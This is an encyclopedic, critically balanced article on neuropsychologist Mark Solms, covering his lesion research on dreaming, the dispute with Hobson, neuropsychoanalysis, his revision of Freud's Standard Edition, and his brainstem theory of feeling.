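# Mark Solms: from neuropsychoanalysis to artificial consciousness research

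## Training, academic posts and the research on dreaming

Mark Solms (born 1961) is a South African neuropsychologist and psychoanalyst who holds the chair of neuropsychology at the University of Cape Town. Neuropsychologists study how mental functions depend on parts of the brain, often by examining people with brain damage. Psychoanalysis, which Sigmund Freud created in the 1890s, is both a talking treatment and a theory that unconscious wishes shape much of what people think and do. Solms became known in the 1990s for his research on how the brain produces dreams. He later helped found neuropsychoanalysis, which combines his two professions, and edited a revised English edition of Freud's works. He now leads a team trying to build an artificial agent with feelings.

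### Education and posts

Solms took all his degrees at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg: a bachelor's in psychology in 1984, an honours degree in 1985, a master's in 1987 and a doctorate in neuropsychology. He later wrote in *The Psychologist* that he was drawn to neuropsychology partly because his brother suffered a brain injury in childhood. His doctoral thesis, *Anoneira and the Neuropsychology of Dreams* ("anoneira" means the absence of dreaming), is dated 1991, but he received the degree in 1992, so both years appear in accounts of his life.

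By then he was probably already living in London. The Sigourney Award's prize biography, *Mark L. Solms, MD, PhD, 2011*, says he moved in 1988. In *The Second Coming of Sigmund Freud*, McGowan (2014) says he left South Africa only after the doctorate, but that is hard to reconcile with his training at London's Institute of Psychoanalysis from 1989 to 1994. He held an academic post in psychology at University College London and a lectureship in neurosurgery at the Royal London Hospital. McGowan writes that he treated people with strokes and other brain injuries on the hospital's rehabilitation ward during the day and studied to become an analyst at night.

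He returned to South Africa in 2002. According to *Professor Mark Solms*, a speaker's biography from Confer, he came back as professor in neuropsychology at Cape Town. While holding that post, he has also done clinical work at the city's Groote Schuur Hospital.

### REM sleep and the brainstem

When Solms began his research, most neuroscientists thought they knew where dreams came from. In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman had discovered REM sleep, a stage marked by rapid eye movements and an active brain. It recurs about every 90 minutes and takes up roughly a quarter of the night. As many as 95% of people woken from REM sleep say they were dreaming, compared with 5 to 10% of those woken from non-REM sleep. Researchers therefore took REM sleep to be the physical side of dreaming. Because almost all mammals have REM sleep, researchers could look for its source in animals.

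Michel Jouvet found the source of REM sleep in cats by removing one part of the brain after another. In 1962 he reported that REM sleep depends on the pons, a region of the brainstem, which is the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord and maintains basic functions such as breathing and wakefulness. (Solms later argued that the upper brainstem generates feeling.) Jouvet's cats continued to have REM sleep without the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain's hemispheres, which handles much of perception, language and planning.

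The Harvard psychiatrist J. Allan Hobson and his colleague Robert McCarley used this to build the activation-synthesis model of dreaming in 1977. Solms (1999) sets out its steps in *The Interpretation of Dreams and the Neurosciences*, an essay for a centenary reprint of Freud's book on dreams. In the model, a small group of cells in the pons releases the chemical acetylcholine, which arouses the forebrain (the hemispheres and the structures deep inside them). The forebrain makes what images it can from the noise it receives. After some minutes, other cells in the pons release noradrenaline and serotonin, which counteract the acetylcholine and stop the dream.

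Freud had held that a dream fulfils, in disguise, a wish the sleeper would not admit to. Hobson and McCarley called the process that starts dreams "motivationally neutral". If they were right, a regular cycle in the brainstem starts the dream, and the sleeper's wishes have no part in it.

There was already evidence against the theory. When David Foulkes changed the question in 1962 and asked people on waking what was passing through their minds, as many as half of the non-REM awakenings yielded a report. Most of these reports were less vivid than REM dreams and more like ordinary thinking, but Hobson himself accepted that a minority could not be told apart from REM dreams. Other laboratories got reports from 50 to 70% of awakenings in the first few minutes of the night, before any REM sleep had occurred, so the sleepers could not have been remembering an earlier REM dream.

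### Asking patients about their dreams

Solms studied dreaming with the lesion method, which infers what a brain region does from what people lose when it is damaged. Neurologists had long used this method to study disorders of speech, skilled movement and recognition. In *The Neuropsychology of Dreams* (1997), Solms tried to extend it to disorders of dreaming.

Solms questioned 361 consecutive patients in detail about any change in how often they dreamed and what their dreams were like, then compared their answers with their brain scans and neurological tests. Zusi's *Perchance to Dream* places the interviews in Johannesburg and London between 1985 and 1995. The dream researcher G. William Domhoff reports in *A New Neurocognitive Theory of Dreams* (2001) that 29 of the patients had no lesion. They made a useful control group because they had gone through the same hospital admission, tests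 and worry as the other patients.

That left 332 people with brain damage. Of these, 200 reported no change in their dreams, so whatever they had lost cannot be essential to dreaming. Surprisingly, dreaming does not need the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first arrive in the cortex, or the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which matters for planning. Another 112 had stopped dreaming, either temporarily or permanently. Solms then concentrated on patients whose damage was confined to one place.

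| Site of the damage | Patients | Change in dreaming |
|---|---|---|
| One or both parietal lobes | 47 | Dreaming stopped, in many cases until the lesion healed |
| White matter deep in both frontal lobes | 9 | Dreaming stopped |
| Frontal-limbic region | 10 | Excessive, very vivid dreams that patients confused with waking life |
| Temporal lobe | 9 | Many more nightmares, of a repetitive kind |
| Visual association cortex | 2 | Dreams without pictures, or with still pictures only |

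The parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, help to represent space. Patients with damage there also did worse on spatial tasks during the period when they had stopped dreaming, and Solms concluded that dreaming depends on the brain's ability to represent space.

Solms had only nine patients to support the frontal finding, so he looked for more evidence in older published reports on leucotomy, an operation that cuts white matter (the brain's wiring) in the frontal lobes. Surgeons used it to treat schizophrenia between 1940 and 1975. The reports covered hundreds of patients, 70 to 90% of whom had stopped dreaming. Most had also lost initiative and curiosity, and Solms saw the same loss in several of his nine patients.

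The sleep researcher William Moorcroft, reviewing the book for American Scientist (1998), praised its thoroughness and its candour about weak points, but noted that none of the data had appeared in a refereed journal. The kind of damage is a more awkward problem. *Cessation of dreaming and ventromesial frontal-region infarcts* (2007) points out that most of Solms's patients had tumours or diffuse injuries, which made it hard to say exactly which tissue mattered. The two groups in the table who stopped dreaming total 56, half of the 112.

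Two case reports, from 2004 and 2006, also conflicted with Solms's account. They described patients who lost all dreaming after damage to the inner surface of the occipital lobe, a visual area where he had predicted the loss of some imagery at most. In *Cessation of Dreaming with Posterior Cortical Lesions*, a Cape Town study that Solms supervised, Mohana acknowledges that researchers have not conclusively established which posterior regions dreaming requires.

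### Can dreaming and REM sleep come apart?

The patients who stopped dreaming had undamaged brainstems. If their REM sleep continued, then REM sleep is not enough to produce a dream. This would not show that the two have separate mechanisms, because REM sleep could still trigger dreaming by acting on the forebrain. Damage to the forebrain would then stop the dreams but not the REM sleep.

Ruling that out requires a double dissociation, in which some people keep REM sleep but lose dreaming and others lose REM sleep but still dream. Solms argued for one in *Dreaming and REM sleep are controlled by different brain mechanisms*, published in Behavioral and Brain Sciences in 2000 with replies from other researchers. The evidence for one half of the dissociation is stronger than the evidence for the other.

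There is good evidence that REM sleep can occur without dreaming. In his 1999 essay, Solms counted 110 published cases in which brain damage ended dreaming, and in every one the damage was in the forebrain and spared the pons. An intact pons is only indirect evidence of intact REM sleep, but researchers have also recorded REM sleep in patients who don't dream. In 1973 a team led by Jus woke leucotomised patients during REM sleep and confirmed that they had no dreams to report. Later recordings at Cape Town showed normal amounts of REM sleep in patients who had stopped dreaming.

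The standing objection is that such patients may still dream but forget their dreams. Nobody can observe a dream directly, so researchers study recall, as *EEG oscillations during sleep and dream recall* points out. *Dream to Predict?* raises this objection about Solms's patients and asks for a replication. In a 2014 paper, *Virtual reality and consciousness inference in dreaming*, Hobson and colleagues granted that the frontal connections appear crucial, but thought laboratory awakenings might be needed to settle whether dreaming or only memory had failed. Nir and Tononi note, however, that patients who report losing their dreams are no more likely to have memory disorders than patients who still dream. That makes forgetting an unlikely explanation for the whole group, and the 1973 awakenings make it even less likely for the leucotomised patients.

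The lesion evidence for dreaming without REM sleep is thin. Solms found 26 published cases in which damage to the pons had eliminated all or nearly all REM sleep. Only one of those patients reported a loss of dreaming, but in the other 25 cases the investigators either could not establish whether dreaming had also been lost or did not consider the question, so these cases do not show that dreaming continued. Confer credits Solms with discovering the double dissociation between REM sleep and dreaming, which overstates the lesion evidence.

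Solms filled the gap with other evidence that people can dream outside REM sleep. People dream as they fall asleep, and they dream more in non-REM sleep as morning approaches. Some people with epilepsy have recurring nightmares set off by temporal lobe seizures, which usually occur during non-REM sleep. But these people have a working pons, so the evidence cannot exclude some background contribution from the brainstem, and Hobson based his defense on that possibility.

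### Dopamine and the wish

Solms proposed that dreams are generated by a bundle of fibres in the frontal white matter, rather than by the pons. These fibres carry dopamine up from the ventral tegmental area, in the midbrain. L-DOPA, a drug that raises dopamine levels, makes dreams far more frequent and vivid without changing the amount or intensity of REM sleep. Antipsychotic drugs, which block dopamine, can stop the excessive dreaming caused by drugs that stimulate this system. Cutting the fibres ends dreaming. Much of the evidence for dopamine's role comes from the drug findings, because a lesion or surgery in that region also severs other connections between the limbic system (which serves emotion and memory) and the frontal cortex.

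The pathway was interesting to a Freudian because of what it does when people are awake. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had described it as the system that makes an animal seek things that will meet its needs. Solms thought this sounded close to libido, the drive that Freud believed supplied the force behind every dream. It also fitted the apathy of the patients who had lost the pathway. He proposed that REM sleep, falling asleep, a seizure or a drug can each arouse the sleeping brain, but that a dream follows only if the arousal engages the seeking system. Freud had described the same arrangement with a business analogy, in which a stray thought from the day is an entrepreneur who needs money for an idea, and the unconscious wish is the capitalist who provides it.

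Solms saw a second match in the order of events. Freud thought that dreaming runs perception backwards, turning thoughts into images. Damage low in the visual system destroys waking sight but removes only part of a dream, such as its images, whereas damage at the highest level of perceptual processing stops dreams entirely. This pattern fits the idea that dreams start at the highest level and work down, though the occipital cases of 2004 and 2006 make the pattern less clear than it seemed in 1999.

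The argument's weakest step is from seeking to wishing. Even if nobody can dream without a working seeking system, the system might supply only a general push, and what people dream about might have little to do with what they want. Freud's claim was about the content of dreams, which none of the lesion or drug studies measured.

### The dispute with Hobson

Hobson (2000), in *The ghost of Sigmund Freud haunts Mark Solms's dream theory*, published alongside Solms's paper, objected to Solms's commitment to Freud and offered activation-synthesis as the simpler and more complete theory. Domhoff (2005) reports that Hobson also played down the number and quality of dreams outside REM sleep and attributed many of them to REM mechanisms working without their usual outward signs. Hobson even wrote that all of sleep is more or less REM sleep. This saves the theory, but if REM mechanisms can operate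 without leaving a trace, it is hard to think of a non-REM dream that would count against it. Solms replied that REM sleep is the best and most frequent trigger of the forebrain's dream network but not the only one, and he cited the seizures as triggers that begin in the forebrain itself.

Later research has supported Solms on the narrower question of whether people can dream outside REM sleep. *Investigation on Neurobiological Mechanisms of Dreaming in the New Decade* treats it as settled that people can dream in any stage of sleep. *Prodromal dreams* agrees, but adds that people woken from REM sleep report dreams more often, and that their reports are longer and more vivid. Hobson's position had also shifted by 2004, when he said in Scientific American's *Freud returns?* that his model allowed for non-REM dreams, though they were much rarer. He also came to accept that a forebrain network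 roughly like the one Solms described is necessary for dreaming and does most to shape what people dream. The remaining dispute was whether the brainstem has to start the process.

Hobson also argued against Freud's theory of dreams, and here he had the stronger case. He granted that brain regions for anxiety, anger and elation shape dreams, but denied that these emotions are wishes. The emotions in dreams are unpleasant as often as pleasant, so a strict wish theory would imply that people wish for bad things half the time. The feelings are not hidden either, since a frightened dreamer knows that the dream is frightening, and Hobson saw no need for a censor that disguises its meaning.

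Domhoff notes that Solms, in a 2002 book with Oliver Turnbull, conceded that Freud may have been wrong about the censor, since dreams could be strange simply because perception runs backwards while the prefrontal cortex is quiet. That leaves Freud's claim that a drive powers the dream. Hobson also said this claim was all that remained of Freud's theory without disguise and censorship, so their views on this point were closer than their tone suggests.

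Freud also held that dreams protect sleep, and Solms thought his findings gave this some support, because everything that triggers a dream also disturbs the sleeper. Tests of the idea have had mixed results. Domhoff objects that small children sleep well although they have not yet developed much dreaming, and that the leucotomised patients slept normally without dreams. *Do dreams really guard sleep?* describes a group of adults who had never dreamed, as waking them from sleep confirmed. They had no more sleep problems than people who rarely dream, but most of the patients in that clinic had sleep apnoea, which makes them poor subjects for testing the idea. In the Cape Town recordings, however, patients who had lost their dreams slept less efficiently.

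Of the critics, Domhoff is the hardest to place in either camp. Domhoff (2004) called the lesion research a major contribution but accused Solms of distorting the history of sleep research to suit Freud. A year later he criticized both Hobson and Solms for assuming, without checking, that dreams are a kind of madness, bizarre and highly emotional. In the 1960s, Frederick Snyder's team had collected 635 reports from 58 young adults on waking from REM sleep. They rated 60 to 80% of the dreams as highly coherent and fewer than 5% as low in coherence. Most of the settings were commonplace, and the most common activity was talking. In Domhoff's view, showing that Hobson was wrong about where dreams begin does not show that dreams have meaning. That would require comparing what people dream about with what occupies them when they are awake, which Solms's study of brain-damaged patients did not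 attempt.

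## Founding neuropsychoanalysis and re-editing Freud

The dream study identified brain regions needed for dreaming but recorded little about the dreamers. To study their wishes, attachments and defences, Solms needed longer contact with patients than a bedside interview allows. During his years in London, he began treating people with brain injuries psychoanalytically, working with Karen Kaplan-Solms, who, like him, is a neuropsychologist and psychoanalyst.

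### Luria's method in the consulting room

Their method came from Alexander Luria, the Soviet founder of neuropsychology, who held that no complex mental function is located in a single part of the brain. For example, to write a word, a person has to pick out its sounds, match them to letters and move the hand smoothly from one letter to the next. Different regions handle these steps, so injuries to them impair writing in different ways.

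Luria's procedure, syndrome analysis, starts with a close description of how the function fails. The examiner then looks for the patient's other difficulties. Someone who writes the wrong letter for similar sounds may also mishear those sounds in speech, which suggests that the damaged region helps tell sounds apart. By repeating this with patients who have other injuries, the examiner gradually works out the components of writing and where the brain handles each one.

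Freud had made a similar argument in an 1891 book on language disorders. Luria began as a Freudian and later renounced psychoanalysis, probably under political pressure, as Ahmari (2026) recounts in a sympathetic profile of Solms for UnHerd. Solms saw syndrome analysis as a way to connect Freud's theory to the brain without finding a single location for the ego or repression. He replaced Luria's tests with the analytic session, in which patients say whatever comes to mind and the analyst attends to what they feel and what they avoid.

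*Clinical Studies in Neuro-Psychoanalysis* (2000), which Solms wrote with Kaplan-Solms, includes several patients with damage to the right hemisphere. A stroke had paralysed one man on the left side, and he had anosognosia, meaning he did not seem to know he was disabled. But in one session he suddenly wept about his arm and asked what he would do if it never recovered. He soon composed himself and went back to behaving as if little was wrong.

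Neurologists had suggested that such patients no longer receive information about the paralysed side, or that they can no longer feel negative emotions. The outburst counts against both ideas, because for a moment the man knew about his arm and grieved over it. Kaplan-Solms and Solms concluded that he was keeping the knowledge out of awareness because he could not bear it.

They then asked, as Luria would have, what other abilities the injury had impaired. The right hemisphere handles much of the brain's spatial processing. They argued that people who cannot represent space properly also struggle to picture others as whole and separate from themselves. Mourning depends on that ability, since the mourner has to accept that something loved is outside their control and has gone. A patient without it falls back on a more infantile way of relating to the world and treats the loss as though it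 had not happened.

There is independent evidence that the knowledge survives. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran put cold water in the left ear of a woman with the same condition, which briefly stimulates the right hemisphere. She then admitted that her arm was paralysed and had been for days. When the effect wore off, she denied the paralysis again and had forgotten admitting it. Solms cited her in Scientific American in 2004 as a case of repression. But the cold water probably acts on attention, so she may have been unable to attend to the knowledge, whether or not it was unbearable. The inference from space to mourning is even weaker, because it rests on the impressions of analysts who already held the theory, and sudden crying is common after a stroke.

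### A field and its opponents

Solms set up the first clinical service of this kind at the Anna Freud Centre in London. He was reportedly the first to use the word "neuropsychoanalysis". The journal *Neuropsychoanalysis*, which he edited with the New York analyst Ed Nersessian, first appeared in 1999, and he founded the International Neuropsychoanalysis Society in 2000. *Revisiting the concept of drive from affective neuroscience (Panksepp) to neuropsychoanalysis (Solms)* dates the movement from the first congress, held that year on emotion. Solms also became science director of the American Psychoanalytic Association.

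Some of the strongest opposition came from inside psychoanalysis. Rachel Blass and Zvi Carmeli published *The case against neuropsychoanalysis* in the International Journal of Psychoanalysis in 2007. They argued that psychoanalysis is about meaning, such as what a dream or symptom expresses for the person who has it, and that an analyst can learn this only by listening to that person. On this view, thinking needs a brain, but even if a dopamine pathway drives every dream, an analyst could not learn from this what a particular dream meant. Blass and Carmeli also thought neuropsychoanalysis was harmful because it encouraged analysts to treat the mind as real only where biology could describe it.

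Yoram Yovell, Solms and Aikaterini Fotopoulou replied in the same journal in 2015. They conceded a good deal, describing a dialogue with neuroscience in their subtitle as "necessary but not sufficient for psychoanalysis". They argued that psychoanalysis makes general claims about memory, emotion and motivation, and that findings about the brain can show such claims to be wrong, but they did not claim that a brain scan could interpret a dream. Blass and Carmeli answered that the reply confirmed their case. An Italian collection of Solms's papers prints the 2007 attack and a defence by Yovell, Solms and Fotopoulou one after the other, according to the contents list at the bookseller laFeltrinelli.

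In one of his most famous cases, Freud traced the illness of Sergei Pankejeff, the "Wolf Man", to a scene of his parents having sex that he had supposedly witnessed as an infant. Freud reconstructed the scene largely from a dream. Whether an infant's brain can store such a scene, and in what form, is a question for neuroscience, and Solms himself says that the memory systems needed for later recall are immature in the first two years of life. Blass and Carmeli are right about interpretation, because no finding about infant memory can establish what the dream meant to Pankejeff. But Freud's explanation of the illness also required his brain to have stored the scene in some form.

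### The Revised Standard Edition

Solms's other long project was revising the *Standard Edition*, James Strachey's translation from the 1950s and 1960s and the main way English readers knew Freud. In InsideHook's *Reading Sigmund Freud in 2024 Can Benefit Your Mental Health* (2024), Solms says the publishers proposed the revision because they were worried by growing criticism of the translation. He was already translating Freud's neuroscientific writings, so they gave him a few extra papers and in 1995 made him the editor. The 24-volume *Revised Standard Edition* came out in 2024.

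Most of the criticism concerned technical terms. Freud often used everyday German words, and Strachey replaced some of them with Greek or Latin ones. Solms kept most of Strachey's choices and corrected those he considered mistakes.

| German term | Ordinary meaning | Strachey | Revised edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trieb* | drive | instinct | drive |
| *das Ich* | the I | ego | ego |
| *Besetzung* | occupation, as of a town by an army | cathexis | cathexis |

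The new translation of *Trieb* affects the theory. German has a separate word for instinct, *Instinkt*. An instinct usually means a fixed pattern of behaviour that an animal inherits, whereas a drive is a pressure that people can learn to satisfy in many ways. Much of psychoanalysis is about what they learn and when.

In a 2025 lecture, Solms defended the terms he had kept. The abstract on the American Psychoanalytic Association (APsA) site names Bruno Bettelheim and Jean Laplanche among the critics he was answering. He first argued that English and German scientists write differently. German anatomists say "little brain" where English ones say "cerebellum", he noted, and nobody accuses the English of distortion. He also argued that Freud was personally involved in Strachey's choices, and that the critics overlook the continuity between Freud's neuroscience and his psychoanalysis.

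The anatomical comparison works better for *Besetzung* than for *das Ich*. "Cerebellum" and "little brain" name the same part of the brain, but *Ich* is also the ordinary German word for "I", and "ego" loses that. Solms accepts that the Latin has a drawback. At disputed points, the printed edition gives the German in square brackets, with a keyword in the margin that refers readers to a glossary.

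The edition adds 56 works that Strachey's had left out. In the diplomat William Bullitt's papers at Yale, Solms found Freud's handwritten contribution to a psychological study of Woodrow Wilson. Bullitt had published the study in the 1960s as a joint work with Freud, but Freud's followers disowned it. The handwritten text includes a long analysis of Christianity that Bullitt had cut. At the Library of Congress, Solms found a passage attacking Americans that Freud had agreed to drop from *The Question of Lay Analysis*. Freud's biographer Ernest Jones had described it as three sentences, but it ran to six paragraphs.

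Solms also rewrote the introductions and notes. Freud had altered details in his case histories to protect his patients, and the new notes include what scholars have since learned about the patients' lives. For *The Interpretation of Dreams*, Solms thought readers needed to know about REM sleep and the research that followed. He was one of the two main parties to the dispute he recounts there, so his account is worth checking against Hobson's.

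Fancher (2025), in *The Revised Standard Edition of the Complete Psychological Works of Sigmund Freud*, described the edition as a valuable resource for scholars. Peter Rudnytsky, a literary scholar at the University of Florida, was much less satisfied. In July 2026, he published *Missing the Mark: Errors and Problems in the Revised Standard Edition* in Psychoanalytic Inquiry. *Rudnytsky CV* lists ten years as editor of American Imago, a journal that Freud co-founded, and the editorship of a book series on the history of psychoanalysis. Solms does not appear to have published a reply. His 2025 lecture predates Rudnytsky's article, and a defence of Strachey's vocabulary would not answer a charge of factual error anyway.

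Four further volumes, the *Complete Neuroscientific Works of Sigmund Freud*, have yet to appear. Solms says in *5 Things Freud Got Right About Your Brain, According to a Neuroscientist* that Freud spent 23 years on neuroscientific research and published more than 200 titles, including four books. Some of this work was on cerebral palsy, on which Freud was a leading European authority. The volumes should make it easier to judge how much of his later psychology Freud had already worked out as a neurologist, a question on which Solms and his critics sharply disagree.

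### *The Only Cure*

Solms made the case for Freud to a general audience in *The Only Cure: Freud and the Neuroscience of Mental Healing*. The book went on sale in Britain on 5 February 2026, according to Hachette UK's *The Only Cure* (2026). His main claim is that psychoanalytic therapy treats the causes of mental suffering, while psychiatric drugs only suppress the symptoms.

On this account, the causes are emotional needs that a person has not learned to meet. Children find ways to get what they need, and with repetition these become automatic. Ahmari gives the example of a girl whose parents showed her affection only when she was in trouble. As a woman she keeps losing her keys, so that her boyfriend has to leave work and help her. She does not choose to do this and cannot remember learning it. Solms places such habits in non-declarative memory, which guides behaviour but cannot be consciously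 recalled. The therapist therefore has to infer the habit from the way it repeats, and help the patient find a better way to meet the need. The phrase "buried memories" in the summary of the American edition on New Books Network's *Mark Solms, "The Only Cure"* is misleading, because memories of this kind cannot be recovered.

Solms relies on effect sizes as evidence that the treatment works. An effect size is the difference between the average scores of treated and comparison patients, divided by the typical spread of the scores. The average treated patient does better than about 66% of the comparison group at an effect size of 0.4, and about 79% at 0.8. Solms reports an average effect size of about 0.4 for psychiatric drugs, about 0.8 for short-term psychoanalytic therapy, and 0.9 or more for long-term therapy, rising above 1.0 at follow-up. He calls this continued improvement the "sleeper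 effect" and says that symptoms gradually return after most other therapies.

The comparison with drugs overstates therapy's advantage. Drug trials usually compare the drug with a placebo, which makes many patients feel better too. Therapy trials often use a waiting list or ordinary care instead, so the same benefit produces a larger measured effect. In 2013, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues pooled 67 trials that compared psychotherapy and medication directly and found almost no difference overall for depression and anxiety.

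The figures also do not show that psychoanalysis works better than other therapies by the end of treatment. Solms puts talk therapy in general at 0.7 to 0.8, so the case for its advantage over other therapies depends on the sleeper effect. Follow-up results are harder to interpret, because by then some patients have dropped out or found other help, and people on the waiting list have usually had their treatment. Solms's theory does not give psychoanalysis a special role either, since he says talk therapies in general help people recognise their needs and meet them.

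Solms has a better argument against the idea that a chemical imbalance causes mental illness. He points out that an opiate relieves a headache, but nobody concludes that a lack of opiates causes headaches. He accepts that drugs can be the best way to manage a psychosis, but denies that they cure it, because patients often relapse soon after they stop taking them. By that test, insulin does not cure diabetes either, yet Solms writes that even short courses of psychoanalysis seem as dependable, for certain conditions, as insulin for type 1 diabetes or the vaccine that prevents cervical cancer. People with type 1 diabetes die without insulin, so a fall in a symptom score is not a comparable result.

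Solms is not an orthodox Freudian. He rejects the death drive, Freud's proposal of 1920 that living things have an urge to return to a lifeless state. That idea fits badly with Solms's own view that drives are demands the body makes in order to have its needs met. He also thinks that Freud went wrong on sex. Freud noticed that people have sex for pleasure and not only to reproduce, and went on to call everything people do purely for pleasure sexual, including a baby's sucking after it has had enough milk. Solms says that the baby is meeting a need for attachment, which has its own chemistry in the brain. (He also departs from Freud in holding that the id is conscious.)

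### Is it still Freud?

The philosopher and retired physician Raymond Tallis reviewed the book for The Guardian in January 2026. Tallis has spent years attacking attempts to explain human life by brain activity, but Hachette UK quotes him calling the book "wide-ranging and engrossing". The publisher chose that quote, which praises the writing and doesn't show whether he accepted the argument.

Other critics asked how much of Freud remains when his ideas are restated as neuroscience. Samuels (2026), in *Reviewing Mark Solms’ The Only Cure*, quotes a passage in which Solms lists substitutions he made in the book, such as "prediction" for "wish" and "automatized" for "primary process". Solms remarks that a find-and-replace on Strachey's translation can make Freud sound like a modern neuroscientist. The passage is about *The Only Cure*, though Samuels takes it as a description of how Solms translates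 Freud. The *Revised Standard Edition* keeps Strachey's technical vocabulary. Samuels's objection to the book is still fair. For Freud, wishes grow out of early experiences of unmet need, and Samuels thinks the word "prediction" leaves this out. People also predict things they do not want. Solms answers that the mind predicts in order to repeat past satisfactions and avoid past harm, which makes prediction "basically the same as wishful processing".

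Samuels objects that Solms changes Freud's words, and the historian of medicine Gilberto Corbellini makes almost the opposite complaint. In *Mark Solms e Freud*, Corbellini (2026) argues that Solms keeps Freud's terms, including "repression", "id" and "pleasure principle", but changes their meanings, so that psychoanalysis gets the credit for evidence that other people collected. He traces the habit to 1976, when Karl Pribram and Merton Gill presented Freud's unpublished *Project* of 1895 as a serious model of the brain that was ahead of its time. He also recalls that in 1934 the psychologist Saul Rosenzweig sent Freud experimental support for repression. Freud replied that his clinical experience made such confirmation unnecessary, though it could do no harm. Solms criticizes Freud for the same attitude.

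Some of Solms's claims give Freud too much credit. Solms says that when Freud proposed unconscious mental processes, people thought the phrase was a contradiction, but the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz had already argued in the 1860s that perception depends on unconscious inferences. Solms also matches Freud's conscious, preconscious and unconscious systems to short-term, declarative and non-declarative memory, a comparison that is harder to judge. Non-declarative memory includes skills such as riding a bicycle, which are not repressed, whereas Freud's unconscious holds wishes that the mind actively keeps out of consciousness.

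Solms has tried to close this gap by redefining repression. He proposes that a child facing a problem it cannot solve may make a bad solution automatic too early and keep using it without reconsidering it. This account explains why the habit persists and why the person cannot recall it. It explains less about why patients resist hearing about it, which is what led Freud to the idea of repression.

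## The theory of feeling developed with Jaak Panksepp and Karl Friston

Since 2012, Solms has argued that consciousness begins in the id, the part of the mind closest to the body's drives, which Freud thought was unconscious. He worked out the brain anatomy behind this idea with Jaak Panksepp, whose seeking system he had used to explain dreams, and the mathematics with Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. *The Hidden Spring* (2021) presents the theory to general readers.

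Solms uses "consciousness" in the sense the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave it in 1974. A creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. A rat could be conscious in this sense without having language or thinking about itself. A thermostat reacts to heat, but there is presumably nothing it is like to be one.

### Panksepp and the conscious id

Panksepp mapped emotions in animals, largely by stimulating their brains electrically. He described seven emotional systems: seeking, lust, fear, rage, care, play, and the panic or grief of separation. In *How and Why Consciousness Arises*, Solms and Friston (2018) trace the fear circuit from the amygdala through the hypothalamus to the periaqueductal grey, a column of cells in the midbrain. Activity in this circuit makes an animal freeze or flee. The animal inherits this response but has to learn what to fear.

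Most neuroscientists accepted that circuits below the cortex drive emotional behaviour. Panksepp claimed, more controversially, that they also produce the feelings. Solms agreed, and in 2012 the two published "The 'Id' Knows More Than the 'Ego' Admits", which divides consciousness into three levels. The most basic is affect, or feelings that are good or bad for the one who has them, such as hunger, pain or fear. The second is conscious perception, and the third is reflection on what one feels and perceives. On this view, perception and thought are unconscious in themselves and become conscious only when feeling extends to them. The cortex supplies working space, rather like a computer's memory.

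In "The Conscious Id" (2013), Solms applied the theory to Freud's model of the mind. Freud had tied consciousness to the ego, which perceives the world and thinks in words. Solms places those abilities in the cortex, and the id, with its drives, in the upper brainstem and limbic system. If feeling arises there, the id is conscious and the ego gets its consciousness from the id. In talks transcribed as *Consciousness as Precision Optimization* (Solms, Douglass and colleagues, 2022), he supports this view by quoting Freud's statement that an emotion is by nature something we are aware of.

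The reversal covers only part of Freud's id, which also held repressed wishes. The brainstem may be able to make someone hungry or afraid, but it is hard to see how it could hold a childhood wish about a parent. Solms agrees that repressed material stays unconscious.

### Evidence from the brainstem

The reticular activating system is a network of cell groups in the upper brainstem that keeps the brain awake. In the late 1940s, Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun showed that cats lose consciousness when this system is cut off from the forebrain. They and their successors concluded that the brainstem sets the level of consciousness, while the cortex supplies its contents. The neuroscientist Christof Koch calls the brainstem nuclei "enablers" but not "content-providers". Solms compares this view to a television, which needs electricity to work but doesn't get its programmes from the power supply.

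Speech depends on the cortex, so no one without a cortex can describe their feelings. Such a description would be strong evidence that feeling does not require a cortex. Without it, Solms has to combine several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | State of the cortex | Can the subject describe feelings? |
|---|---|---|
| Coma after a small brainstem lesion | Intact | No |
| Children with hydranencephaly | Mostly or wholly absent | No |
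| Rats without a cortex | Removed soon after birth | No |
| Electrical stimulation of the brainstem | Intact | Yes |
| Loss of the insula or prefrontal lobes | Partly destroyed | Yes |

The smallest brainstem lesion known to cause coma measures two cubic millimetres, about the size of a match head. Such a lesion could cause coma whether the brainstem generates consciousness or only enables the cortex to generate it. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms (2019) argues that consciousness disappears with the brainstem's arousal but survives the loss of the cortex, and calls this a double dissociation. It is only a one-way dependence, because a double dissociation would also require people who kept cortical consciousness after losing the brainstem's contribution, and Solms's own theory rules such cases out.

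The behaviour of children with hydranencephaly, in whom fluid fills most of the space where the cerebral hemispheres should be, is hard to explain if the brainstem only powers the cortex. On that view, the children should be awake but feel nothing. In October 2004, the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five affected families and recorded four hours of video. The children, aged between ten months and five years, smiled and laughed when pleased, and fussed, arched their backs or cried when they were not. They preferred familiar people, toys and tunes. Some kicked at hanging trinkets to make a noise, or worked switches to start a favourite toy.

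The children's smiling and crying may be reflexes, but kicking a trinket for the noise is not, because the child has to learn what the kick does. Solms cannot treat this learning as proof of feeling, however, because he insists elsewhere that people can learn without awareness, and much of his argument about the hard problem depends on that claim. His better argument is that the children's expressions fit their situations in many ways. A sceptic who still denies that they have feelings would have trouble granting feelings to any infant too young to speak.

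There are also two anatomical complications. Many children with hydranencephaly keep some remnants of cortex, so "born without a cortex" is often an exaggeration. Young brains also reorganise after damage. Solms himself cites children whose right hemisphere took over the work of the left hemisphere after surgeons removed the left. The brainstem of a child who never had a working cortex may likewise take on functions that it does not have in other people.

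Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth can still climb, swim, groom, play and defend themselves, and the females raise pups, though less competently than usual. Adult animals without a cortex are, if anything, more emotional than intact ones. Yet in *Précis of The Hidden Spring*, Solms (2021) says that innate reflexes and instincts are automatic and need not be conscious. Mating and self-defence are instincts, so by his own rule they are weak evidence that the rats feel anything.

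Electrical stimulation avoids the problem of reflexes because the patients can say what they feel. In one case, surgeons stimulated the substantia nigra, in the midbrain, and the patient became suicidally depressed until they turned the current off. But this patient had an intact cortex, which received the signals, so the case cannot show where the feeling arose. Solms answers that similar emotional responses occur in animals and children without a cortex, but these subjects cannot report what they feel, so their responses do not establish beyond doubt that they feel anything.

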